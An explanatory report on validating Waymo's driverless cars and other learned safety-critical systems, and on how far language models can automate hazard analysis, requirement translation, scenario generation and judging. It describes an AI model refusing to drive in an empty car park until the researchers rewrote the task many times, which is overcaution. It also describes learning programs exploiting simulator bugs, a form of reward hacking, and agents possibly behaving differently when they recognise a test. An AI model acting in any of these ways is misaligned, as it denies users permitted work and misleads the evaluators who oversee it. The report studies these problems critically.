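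Before the driverless launches in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. In every group, the car had to have no more collisions than the model driver, both in total and among those likely to cause serious injury. The car met this criterion. To check that each group was hard enough to be informative, Waymo varied the model driver's response time and added scenarios if the number of collisions didn't change significantly.

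The car can pass a collision avoidance test despite hitting something, as long as the model driver hits it too. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the results do not give a crash rate. The crash rate comes from the second criterion, for which Waymo reruns recorded drives with the new software and combines real collisions with simulated ones. The collision avoidance tests leave out dangers that the car itself creates, such as passing a school bus while children are getting off.

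Interpreting the scores still takes judgement. In one group of simulated pedestrian crossings, a new release had more collisions than its predecessor. Engineers found that it was braking early and hard where the old version had passed close to the pedestrian. They considered this more cautious and made no changes, since the group still met the criterion. They may well have been right, but someone who saw only the collision counts would have concluded that the new release was less cautious.

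### How well the simulator matches the road

Waymo's simulator runs the same perception, prediction and planning software as the car. For most of the scenarios, the company recorded real sensor data on a test track and then changed the speeds or positions of the other road users to make the conflict more urgent. This avoids much of the perception gap that misled the simulated model car. The simulator also delays each part of the software by its 95th-percentile running time on the road, so the simulated car reacts about as slowly as a real one does when its software is running slowly.

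Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track with the same software, using soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies, and compares each run with its simulated counterpart. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most pairs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, as it would be if it braked later.

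Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator is conservative in this sense, but they do not publish the number of collisions or how many pairs disagreed. The first condition can hide false confidence because it compares only totals. If the simulated car hit the dummy in 10 of the 70 scenarios and the real car hit it in 8, with only 5 scenarios in common, the simulator would meet the condition but miss 3 of the 8 real collisions. Being ahead is also not always the worse case, since the car may pass before a pedestrian steps out.

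Even if all 70 pairs agreed, the disagreement rate in scenarios like these could still be as high as about 4% by the 3/n rule. The pairs also include no collisions with other vehicles, because staging them would be too dangerous, although 52% of the scenarios involve vehicles.

Waymo has published better evidence that its simulator is repeatable. It ran the whole set of scenarios about ten times with the same software, and the collision score typically changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group. That is reassuring after the variation at GoMentum, but it doesn't rule out errors that the simulator repeats in every run.

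Waymo now also uses a world model, which it announced in February (Waymo, 2026). It adapted the model from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, and trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and other road users' behaviour, or describe a scene in words. If the simulated car takes a very different route from the recorded one, a reconstruction of the drive has gaps where the cameras recorded nothing. The world model can fill in these gaps.

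Genie 3 learned from a wide range of videos, so it may miss fewer of the same situations as the driving software than a model trained only on Waymo's own recordings would. But the announcement contains only demonstrations. It reports no error for the simulated lidar, no test of whether other road users react realistically and no comparison of simulated results with real ones. On the scale that Oefinger and colleagues proposed, the videos are relevant to the first two levels, and only the fifth would justify using a simulated result as evidence of safety. The examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. None shows a school bus or a coned-off freeway lane, although Waymo may have simulated both without publishing the results.

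### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's Safety Impact page compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The rates are in crashed vehicles per million miles and cover data through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
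| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The counts include every such crash that involved contact with a moving or stopped Waymo car in traffic, regardless of fault. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected, 7 instead of 93. The smallest significant reduction in injury crashes was 48%, for rear-end crashes.

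Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. An estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The main finding does not depend on the adjustment, because the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks don't use it and show reductions at least as large.

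The percentage reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the city. In San Francisco, the human benchmark is 6.71 and Waymo's rate is 0.67, a reduction of 90%. In Phoenix, the rates are 1.95 and 0.56, a reduction of 71%. The reductions differ mainly because the human crash rates differ. If Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix, its overall percentage reduction would fall even if its cars drove exactly as before.

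The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo with it measures the effect of replacing typical driving, which is a lower standard than the attentive model driver in Waymo's own tests. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used a somewhat stricter benchmark, human drivers of cars built between 2018 and 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

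The serious-injury figures correspond to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which is enough to put the reduction between roughly 85% and 99%. Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. In Atlanta alone, the page shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no such crashes about 15% of the time.

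Waymo does not report a separate rate for deaths because it has not driven far enough. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even zero deaths would barely be enough to show an improvement. Waymo also pools results from many versions of its software, so the totals are weak evidence of how safe the latest version is.

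Critics object more to what Waymo's safety statistics leave out than to how they are calculated. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that technical safety targets need to be considered alongside legal, regulatory and wider ethical concerns. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Incidents like this one and the two failures below rarely appear in Waymo's statistics, because the statistics are based on federal crash reports.

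### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus. Waymo told the agency it had finished updating the software on all affected vehicles on 17 November, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives these dates. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

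On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete. Opening the inquiry does not mean that NHTSA found the repair defective, and the published filing does not give the total number of incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

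Waymo replies that it has received no citations involving school buses since March 2026. That doesn't establish that there were no violations, since a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it. Schools also close for much of the summer, which reduces the opportunities for violations.

The update may have reduced the rate of violations even though most incidents came after it. Suppose there were 12 violations in 10,000 encounters with stopped buses before the update and 20 in 40,000 afterwards. Most violations would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen by more than half. NHTSA would need the number of encounters before and after the update to know whether it had an effect. But the duty applies at every bus, so the cars would still be breaking the law even at a lower rate.

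### Driving into closed freeway lanes

On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing signs that said the ramps were closed. The company paused freeway rides and, in June, filed a recall citing more than a dozen such entries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that it resumed the rides later in the year.

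On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department says the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries on Route 101 and has called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It has since stopped driverless freeway rides in every city.

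Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. One came after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and Waymo did not yet have a final repair (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

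The 82% reduction is consistent with the freeway ban. The crash comparison leaves out freeways, and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, even though it can endanger every worker there.

### Where the two failures came from

The public record answers only the last of these four questions with any confidence.

| Question | School buses | Closed freeway lanes |
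|---|---|---|
| Was the requirement missing? | Perhaps incomplete | Unlikely after May |
| Was the scenario untested? | Not public | Not public, but closures vary widely |
| Was the simulator wrong? | Not public | Not public |
| Did the fix fail? | It did not stop all violations | Earlier measures did not stop further entries |

Waymo's criteria include turning traffic laws into testable requirements, so it would be surprising if the company had no requirement for school buses. Its wording may have been the problem. According to Reuters, the defect could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. A verdict rule that checks only whether the car stops would pass such a run. The law requires something closer to

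G(bus is signalling → car does not pass it)

where G again means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if this, then that". The recall over police hand signals also concerned cars that did not stay stopped. The two defects might share a cause, such as software that treats a stopped car as free to go once the way looks clear, but nobody has published evidence of this.

Waymo may also have had the right requirement but tested it in too few scenarios. The tests may have left out a bus stopped on the far side of a wide road, for example, or one whose stop arm is hidden by another vehicle. Waymo's cars can ask a human agent for help in unusual situations, so a test of the software alone would miss a mistake that the car and the agent make together. The simulator could also be inaccurate, for example if its warning lights are easier to detect than real ones. Choosing between these explanations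 would require recordings of the failures and the results of the same scenarios in simulation.

Waymo knew of the freeway requirement by June, when it filed the first recall. After that, it may have tested too narrow a range of closures. Police cars, cones, signs and trucks can all close a lane, and a repair that works for closed ramps may not work for a closure in the middle of the road. For now, Waymo has narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) by keeping driverless cars off freeways. This prevents them from entering more freeway closures but does not make the software better at recognising closures.

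### Using the road to correct the tests

Waymo has planned from early on to check its predictions against how its cars perform on the road. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company says that monitoring after release shows whether the cars meet the measures it used to approve them. Favarò and colleagues describe how the results lead to changes. Engineers compare what the cars did with what they should have done and look for missing or insufficient requirements. Any risk still above "very low" after mitigation gets a deadline and needs a formal review.

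Waymo also draws new scenarios from road testing. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launches, Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these events (25%), so the team added more. Forty-six of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. The collection already drew on crash databases and years of driving, so a gap this large suggests that no team could list all the necessary scenarios in advance.

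When a driver takes over and the simulator predicts that the car would otherwise have collided, the event reveals a gap in the scenarios. It cannot show whether the simulator is accurate, because the driver prevented whatever would have happened. These events also require someone at the wheel. When *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) appeared, a trained operator had been in the driver's seat for most of the company's 20 million miles. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so Waymo has to find near misses in the recordings.

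Waymo can check the simulator by rerunning real crashes and violations, along with ordinary encounters. With enough of both, the methods for combining paired results could correct the predicted rates. Manufacturers could likewise rerun the incidents they report under the UN rules.

Crashes alone would reveal errors in the simulator's predictions slowly. Suppose the simulator predicts 0.3 airbag crashes per million miles for a new release, or 1.5 in the first 5 million miles, and the cars have four. Even if the prediction were right, four or more would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so Waymo could not be sure that the simulator was wrong. Events such as hard braking or encounters with school buses are much more common and would reveal an error sooner. Waymo's Safety Impact page shows how many crashes happened but not how many Waymo had predicted, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

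Monitoring also needs a rule for deciding whether the car drove correctly. If a car does not recognise a school bus's stop arm, software that relies on the car's own perception will not record a violation. Waymo can have people or a separate program review the recordings, but the first school bus investigation began with a video from outside the company. Regularly comparing its records with reports from schools and road crews would help Waymo catch failures that the car cannot detect.

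Before driverless service resumes on freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, who can stop a car from entering a closure while the company counts how often it would have done so. If the cars handled 300 varied closures without needing help, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1% per closure. A fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could still drive into as many as ten of them.

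## Which steps can be automated, and why a benchmark is easier

Waymo's cars will have to encounter hundreds of real lane closures before anyone can say how often they drive into a closed lane. By contrast, a team that retrains a pedestrian detector can test it on thousands of stored photographs in about an hour. The photographs already have boxes around the people, so a program can compare those boxes with the detector's and compute a single score.

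Such a test, called a benchmark, also needs people, but mostly to set it up. They choose the photographs, draw the boxes and decide how much overlap counts as a detection. Every later network gets its score without further decisions. For the braking cars, plasma controllers and insulin pumps, people had to make decisions at almost every step.

| Step | Benchmark | Learned safety-critical system |
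|---|---|---|
| Decide what the system must do | Settled when someone chose the task | Engineers work from hazards, laws and users' needs |
| State it precisely | One score | A formula or verdict rule for each requirement |
| Produce the tests | A stored collection | Scenarios that unfold differently depending on what the system does |
| Judge the results | Compare them with the labels | A new run has no label |
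| Check the simulator | Not needed | Paired tests for each intended use |
| Repair the system | Retrain and look at the score | Change the data, network, controller, ODD or requirement |
| Confirm the result in reality | Usually left out | Track tests, trials and monitoring |

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim that a system is ready for use can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Automating six of the seven steps would save a lot of work, but the claim would still be weak if the seventh step were done badly.

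### Finding and rating hazards

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. A fixed table turns the three ratings into a risk class, which determines how strict the later safety work must be.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 of these analyses from industrial projects and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. All concerned the same fault, a car that drives forward or speeds up when it should not. When given a few worked examples, the models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on naming everyone at risk, but no more than 0.20 on whether the hazardous event followed from the scenario.

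The models were also poor at choosing the risk class. The best one scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of hazards they wrongly put in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures, from 14.9% to 41.0%. Yet a model prompted this way had the highest accuracy, 53%, probably because the lowest class is common, so a model that underestimates risk is often right.

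Two engineers agreed on about 90% of the reference answers. They were reviewing existing analyses, which is easier than writing new ones.

The models were also given the fault and the scenario. *ARGOS* (2026) points out that automated hazard analysis usually starts from a fixed list of the system's functions. If the list says only "stop for school buses", the analysis may miss the case where a car stops and then drives on, as Waymo's cars could.

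### Formulas with the wrong meaning

Language models are better at translating a written requirement into temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from software documents, asking each model to translate each requirement five times. Newcomb and Ochoa checked all 450 answers by hand and found that 63% to 83% were right, depending on the model.

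Only two formulas had incorrect syntax. Far more often, a formula left out part of the requirement (32 cases) or could be true when the system broke the requirement (23 cases). One requirement allowed an operator to override an automatic mode, except under two conditions. A typical wrong answer was

G(automatic mode is on and neither condition holds → override is allowed at the next step).

An "if–then" formula is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. When one of the two conditions holds, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the system allows the forbidden override. Only 5 of the 30 answers to this requirement were right, and four of the six models never got it right.

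The same mistake could affect the braking car. Suppose the requirement is that the driver can switch off automatic braking, except above 50 km/h. A car whose driver can switch it off at any speed would satisfy a formula that covers only speeds up to 50 km/h. An engineer can catch this without knowing temporal logic, but someone has to think of a run that breaks the requirement and check that it violates the formula.

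Each model found a correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements within five tries, but a person still has to recognise which one is correct, so asking several times helps less than it seems to. Agreement between tries is not a reliable guide to correctness. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on the first try but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways.

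Software can enforce grammar much more easily than meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) describes syntax checks and examples that help small language models write formulas. It reports that one such model's share of well-formed formulas rose from 10% to 93%, but only 38.5% had the right meaning. A larger model reached 78.6%.

Higher scores reported elsewhere can cover only part of the task. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports that translation systems often exceed 90% accuracy on benchmarks, but one of the tools it discusses needs text in which someone has already linked each phrase to a variable in the system. That link mattered at GoMentum, where the formula measured distance from the centre of the car instead of its outline.

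Real documents can also be harder than benchmark sentences. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a much older model, correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one case it translated "unless" as "not", which left out the point at which the rule stops applying.

### RoadLogic, from description to simulation

Once an engineer has described a scenario formally, software can do much more of the work. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, present an open-source tool that turns a description of what should happen into simulated runs. For an overtaking manoeuvre, the description amounts to this:

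- Car 1 starts 10 to 20 m behind car 2, in the same lane.
- Car 1 moves into a lane to the left of car 2.
- Car 1 gets 1 to 10 m ahead.
- Car 1 ends up 5 to 10 m ahead of car 2, in the same lane.

The engineer does not have to choose the speeds or the moment of each lane change. RoadLogic works them out as follows:

1. It converts the description into an automaton, a chart of stages with a condition for moving from each stage to the next.
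2. A logic solver looks for a plan that passes through every stage. It treats the road as a grid of cells one metre long and one lane wide, and built-in rules forbid collisions and consecutive lane changes.
3. A motion planner drives the simulated cars through the positions in the plan, within the limits of how cars can move.
4. A monitor checks the recorded run against the automaton. If they do not match, RoadLogic discards the run and makes a new plan.

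The team tried seven scenarios, including following another car and avoiding a parked one. All ten runs of each scenario matched the description, and most scenarios took minutes to process. But runs of the same scenario were very similar because the solver tended to change only the last step of its previous plan. The team then drew distances and other parameters at random and asked for 50 runs of each scenario. These runs were more varied, but some did not match the description and others timed out.

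One run matched the written description but wasn't overtaking in the usual sense. Car 1 moved into the left lane and got ahead, and then car 2 moved into the left lane behind it. The cars ended in the same lane in the right order, so every condition held. Engineers can exclude such runs by requiring car 2 to stay in its lane, but the monitor could not flag the problem because it checked the run only against the description.

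RoadLogic's monitor also differs from a verdict rule because it checks whether the overtaking happened, not whether a car under test drove safely. In these experiments, the same motion planner controlled every car. To test a braking system, an engineer would put it in control of one car and add a safety requirement.

The tested car might change the scenario. Suppose the scenario requires another car to cut in 5 to 10 m ahead, but the tested car brakes early and leaves a gap of 12 m. The monitor would discard the run, even though the tested car drove well. Discarding many such runs would make the car look worse than it is.

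### Letting a language model write the scenario

In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by first planning the dangerous manoeuvre against a car that does not react, then working out the car's reaction. A language model writes the specification from a description in words. A checker looks for errors in its form, such as a rule that lets the car respond before the danger is visible. A solver then changes an existing traffic scene as little as possible to satisfy the specification.

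In October 2026, six language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, made 698 attempts. Of these, 152 (22%) produced a valid scenario, compared with 100 (14%) when the models wrote optimisation code instead. In the comparison the team had planned in advance, the advantage was only 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The checker rejected 111 of the first drafts. These drafts gave 3 valid scenarios when run unchanged and 15 after repair. But most drafts with no errors of form failed too. A common mistake was to keep a turning or crossing vehicle on the tested car's own road from the start, which makes the manoeuvre impossible. With one of the models, the system produced valid scenarios for 11 of the 16 crash types that the data could represent, though four of the 11 had only one valid attempt.

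A low success rate is tolerable if software can discard the failures. In the main experiments, which used specifications from the team's own library, the monitor accepted 204 scenarios, and independent checks confirmed 203 of them. It also rejected 81 valid scenarios, which mostly wastes computing time.

But this filter depends on the specification being right. Zeng and colleagues show six valid scenarios that came from language models' drafts. The monitor accepted only three, because the drafts contained the mistaken rule about the road. The team could tell that the other three were valid because people had written a separate check for each crash type.

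### Judging a run without the right answer

Fixed rules give consistent verdicts, but they can penalise sensible driving. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li et al., 2025) applied a widely used set of driving rules to trained human drivers, who scored only 0.87 out of 1 for lane keeping on one set of recordings. The lane-keeping rule fails any car that stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped vehicle. One researcher then labelled 663 pairs of paths that differed in lane keeping and progress, and judged the human driver's path better in 608 of them.

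Vision-language models, which work with images as well as text, might recognise such exceptions. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 1,083 clips of human driving that people had labelled as reasonable or unreasonable. GPT-5.4 judged 77% of the clips correctly, but 77% were labelled reasonable, so a program that approved every clip would have done equally well.

A better measure is how often a judge gives a reasonable clip a higher score than an unreasonable one. Guessing gives 50%.

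| Judge | Reasonable clip scored higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% |
| Fixed driving rules | 57.7% |
| DriveJudge | 78.9% |

DriveJudge is a smaller model that the team trained on human verdicts. It decides which rules apply to a scene, and ordinary programs then measure how well the car followed them:

score = Σ gᵢ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ gᵢ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score for rule i, wᵢ is its weight and gᵢ is how relevant the model thinks the rule is, from 0 to 1. Suppose a car scores 0 for lane keeping and 1 for three other equally weighted rules. Its overall score is 0.75 if all four rules apply and 1 if the model decides that lane keeping does not.

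This division of work is sensible, but the comparison puts fixed rules at a disadvantage because the team chose clips in which human drivers had scored badly under those rules. The method also adds a way to miss failures, since the model can switch off a rule that matters. A safety tester should at least keep the collision rule always on.

Language models are much better judges when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model judged whether descriptions of driving videos matched human annotations. On 100 descriptions, its agreement with people was 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A new simulated run lacks the correct answers that a benchmark provides.

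### Optimisers that exploit the simulator

Developers can overfit to a benchmark or a simulator by choosing whichever network scores best on it. Suppose 1,000 controllers all have a true score of 70, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 5. The best simulated score will be about 86, but that controller's true score will still be 70. With a million controllers, the best simulated score rises to about 94.

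A learning program can make this worse by seeking out situations that the simulator models incorrectly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which programs learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to use a bug to "surf" on boxes and get around the hiders' walls. The researchers had fixed an earlier bug, but the programs kept finding new ones. *The Open Ant* (2026) reports that controllers for a research robot also exploited simulator errors in early experiments. Falsification has the opposite problem, because a search for failures may find failures that would not happen in reality.

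A more accurate simulator does not necessarily produce better controllers. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) took a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move and trained 18 copies of it a little more on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's movements better than the original, one step and eight steps ahead. Yet controllers trained in 13 of them failed, while controllers trained in the original could walk. The test robot was a conventional physics simulation, so the results do not show what would happen on hardware.

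The simulator's accuracy on short predictions was also a misleading guide to its accuracy on longer ones. With 30% of its connections removed, the network kept 90% of its skill at predicting one step ahead, but only 39% at predicting two seconds ahead. The simulator's estimate of its uncertainty was also far too small. About 68% of outcomes should have fallen within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did.

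One check did rank the simulators well in a secondary test. Singh took a controller already known to walk, ran it in each simulator, and looked at how it did. This check requires a working controller, which a team building its first one does not have. Fitting a conventional simulator to a robot is also hard to automate. The position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) warns that fitting can take extensive engineering and that the fitted values may not work in another simulator.

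### Choosing a repair

Software can also retrain a system on the failures it finds. Zeng and colleagues did this with a learned planner, a program that chooses a car's path. They tested the planner in 616 dangerous scenarios and in ordinary versions of the same scenes.

| Added to the training data | Failures in dangerous scenarios | Change in distance covered in ordinary scenes (percentage points of a human driver's distance) |
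|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.8% | – |
| Ordinary scenes | 40.5% | +1.3 |
| Dangerous scenarios | 34.0% | −1.1 |
| Dangerous scenarios, with a gap of at least 1.5 s | 26.7% | −3.7 |
| The same, with harder braking by the vehicle ahead | 24.2% | −4.2 |

Most of the improvement came from showing the planner examples in which the car stayed at least 1.5 seconds behind the other vehicle, rather than from how the team generated the scenarios. A different scenario generator with the same minimum gap also reduced failures, to 21.7%, but it reduced the distance covered by 4.5 points.

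The team picked 1.5 seconds using a separate set of scenarios. A program could do that, but someone would first have to specify how much slower driving is acceptable for each failure avoided. In REAL, people likewise decide whether to revise the requirements or the ODD.

### Waiting for real results

Physical tests take time, however good the software is. At the pace of the GoMentum tests, repeating all 1,294 simulated tests on the track would have taken at least 200 hours. Software can choose more informative tests, but it cannot make rare collisions on the road happen sooner.

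General-purpose AI agents add another difficulty because they may behave differently if they recognise a test. Even with realistic images, the instructions or the task can reveal that it is a test. In *DrivingBench* (2026), language models steered a real Toyota Corolla. GPT-6 Astra refused to drive in an empty car park until the researchers presented the task differently and rewrote their instructions many times. In another evaluation, it had refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. Its behaviour clearly depended on more than the camera images, though these results don't show that it recognised either test. Testers should therefore use the same instructions and controls as in real service, and compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its later behaviour in service.

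### What better models could change

Many of these results are arguably already out of date. Newcomb and Ochoa tested GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, especially in translating requirements, where engineers can test each formula on example runs and send it back for correction.

Simulators may also become harder to exploit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes training a simulator against a program that searches for the behaviour the simulator predicts worst, so that it improves in the places an optimiser would exploit. Controllers trained in it did nearly as well as possible on standard control problems. However, the method works best when researchers can choose which data to collect, and the paper leaves other cases to future work. A car company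 cannot drive a faulty car at pedestrians to collect data for its simulator.

Fleets provide real data on a much larger scale. Software could search Waymo's recordings and rerun real encounters in simulation, which would automate much of the checking for ordinary driving. But fleet data arrive only after launch and are scarcest for the rarest events, and a new reactor has no fleet to provide data for its first plasma.

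The evidence supports automating scenario generation, simulation, formal rule checking and much of retraining. Language models can also draft formulas, if someone tests the formulas on runs that should fail. The models are not yet reliable enough to rate hazards or judge unfamiliar driving alone. Nobody has found a general automatic check for whether a simulator is good enough to train a controller.

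A better model could predict more accurately how many collisions a 1.5-second gap would prevent and how much it would slow traffic. The manufacturer and the regulator would still have to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable, and be accountable for that decision if someone was hurt.
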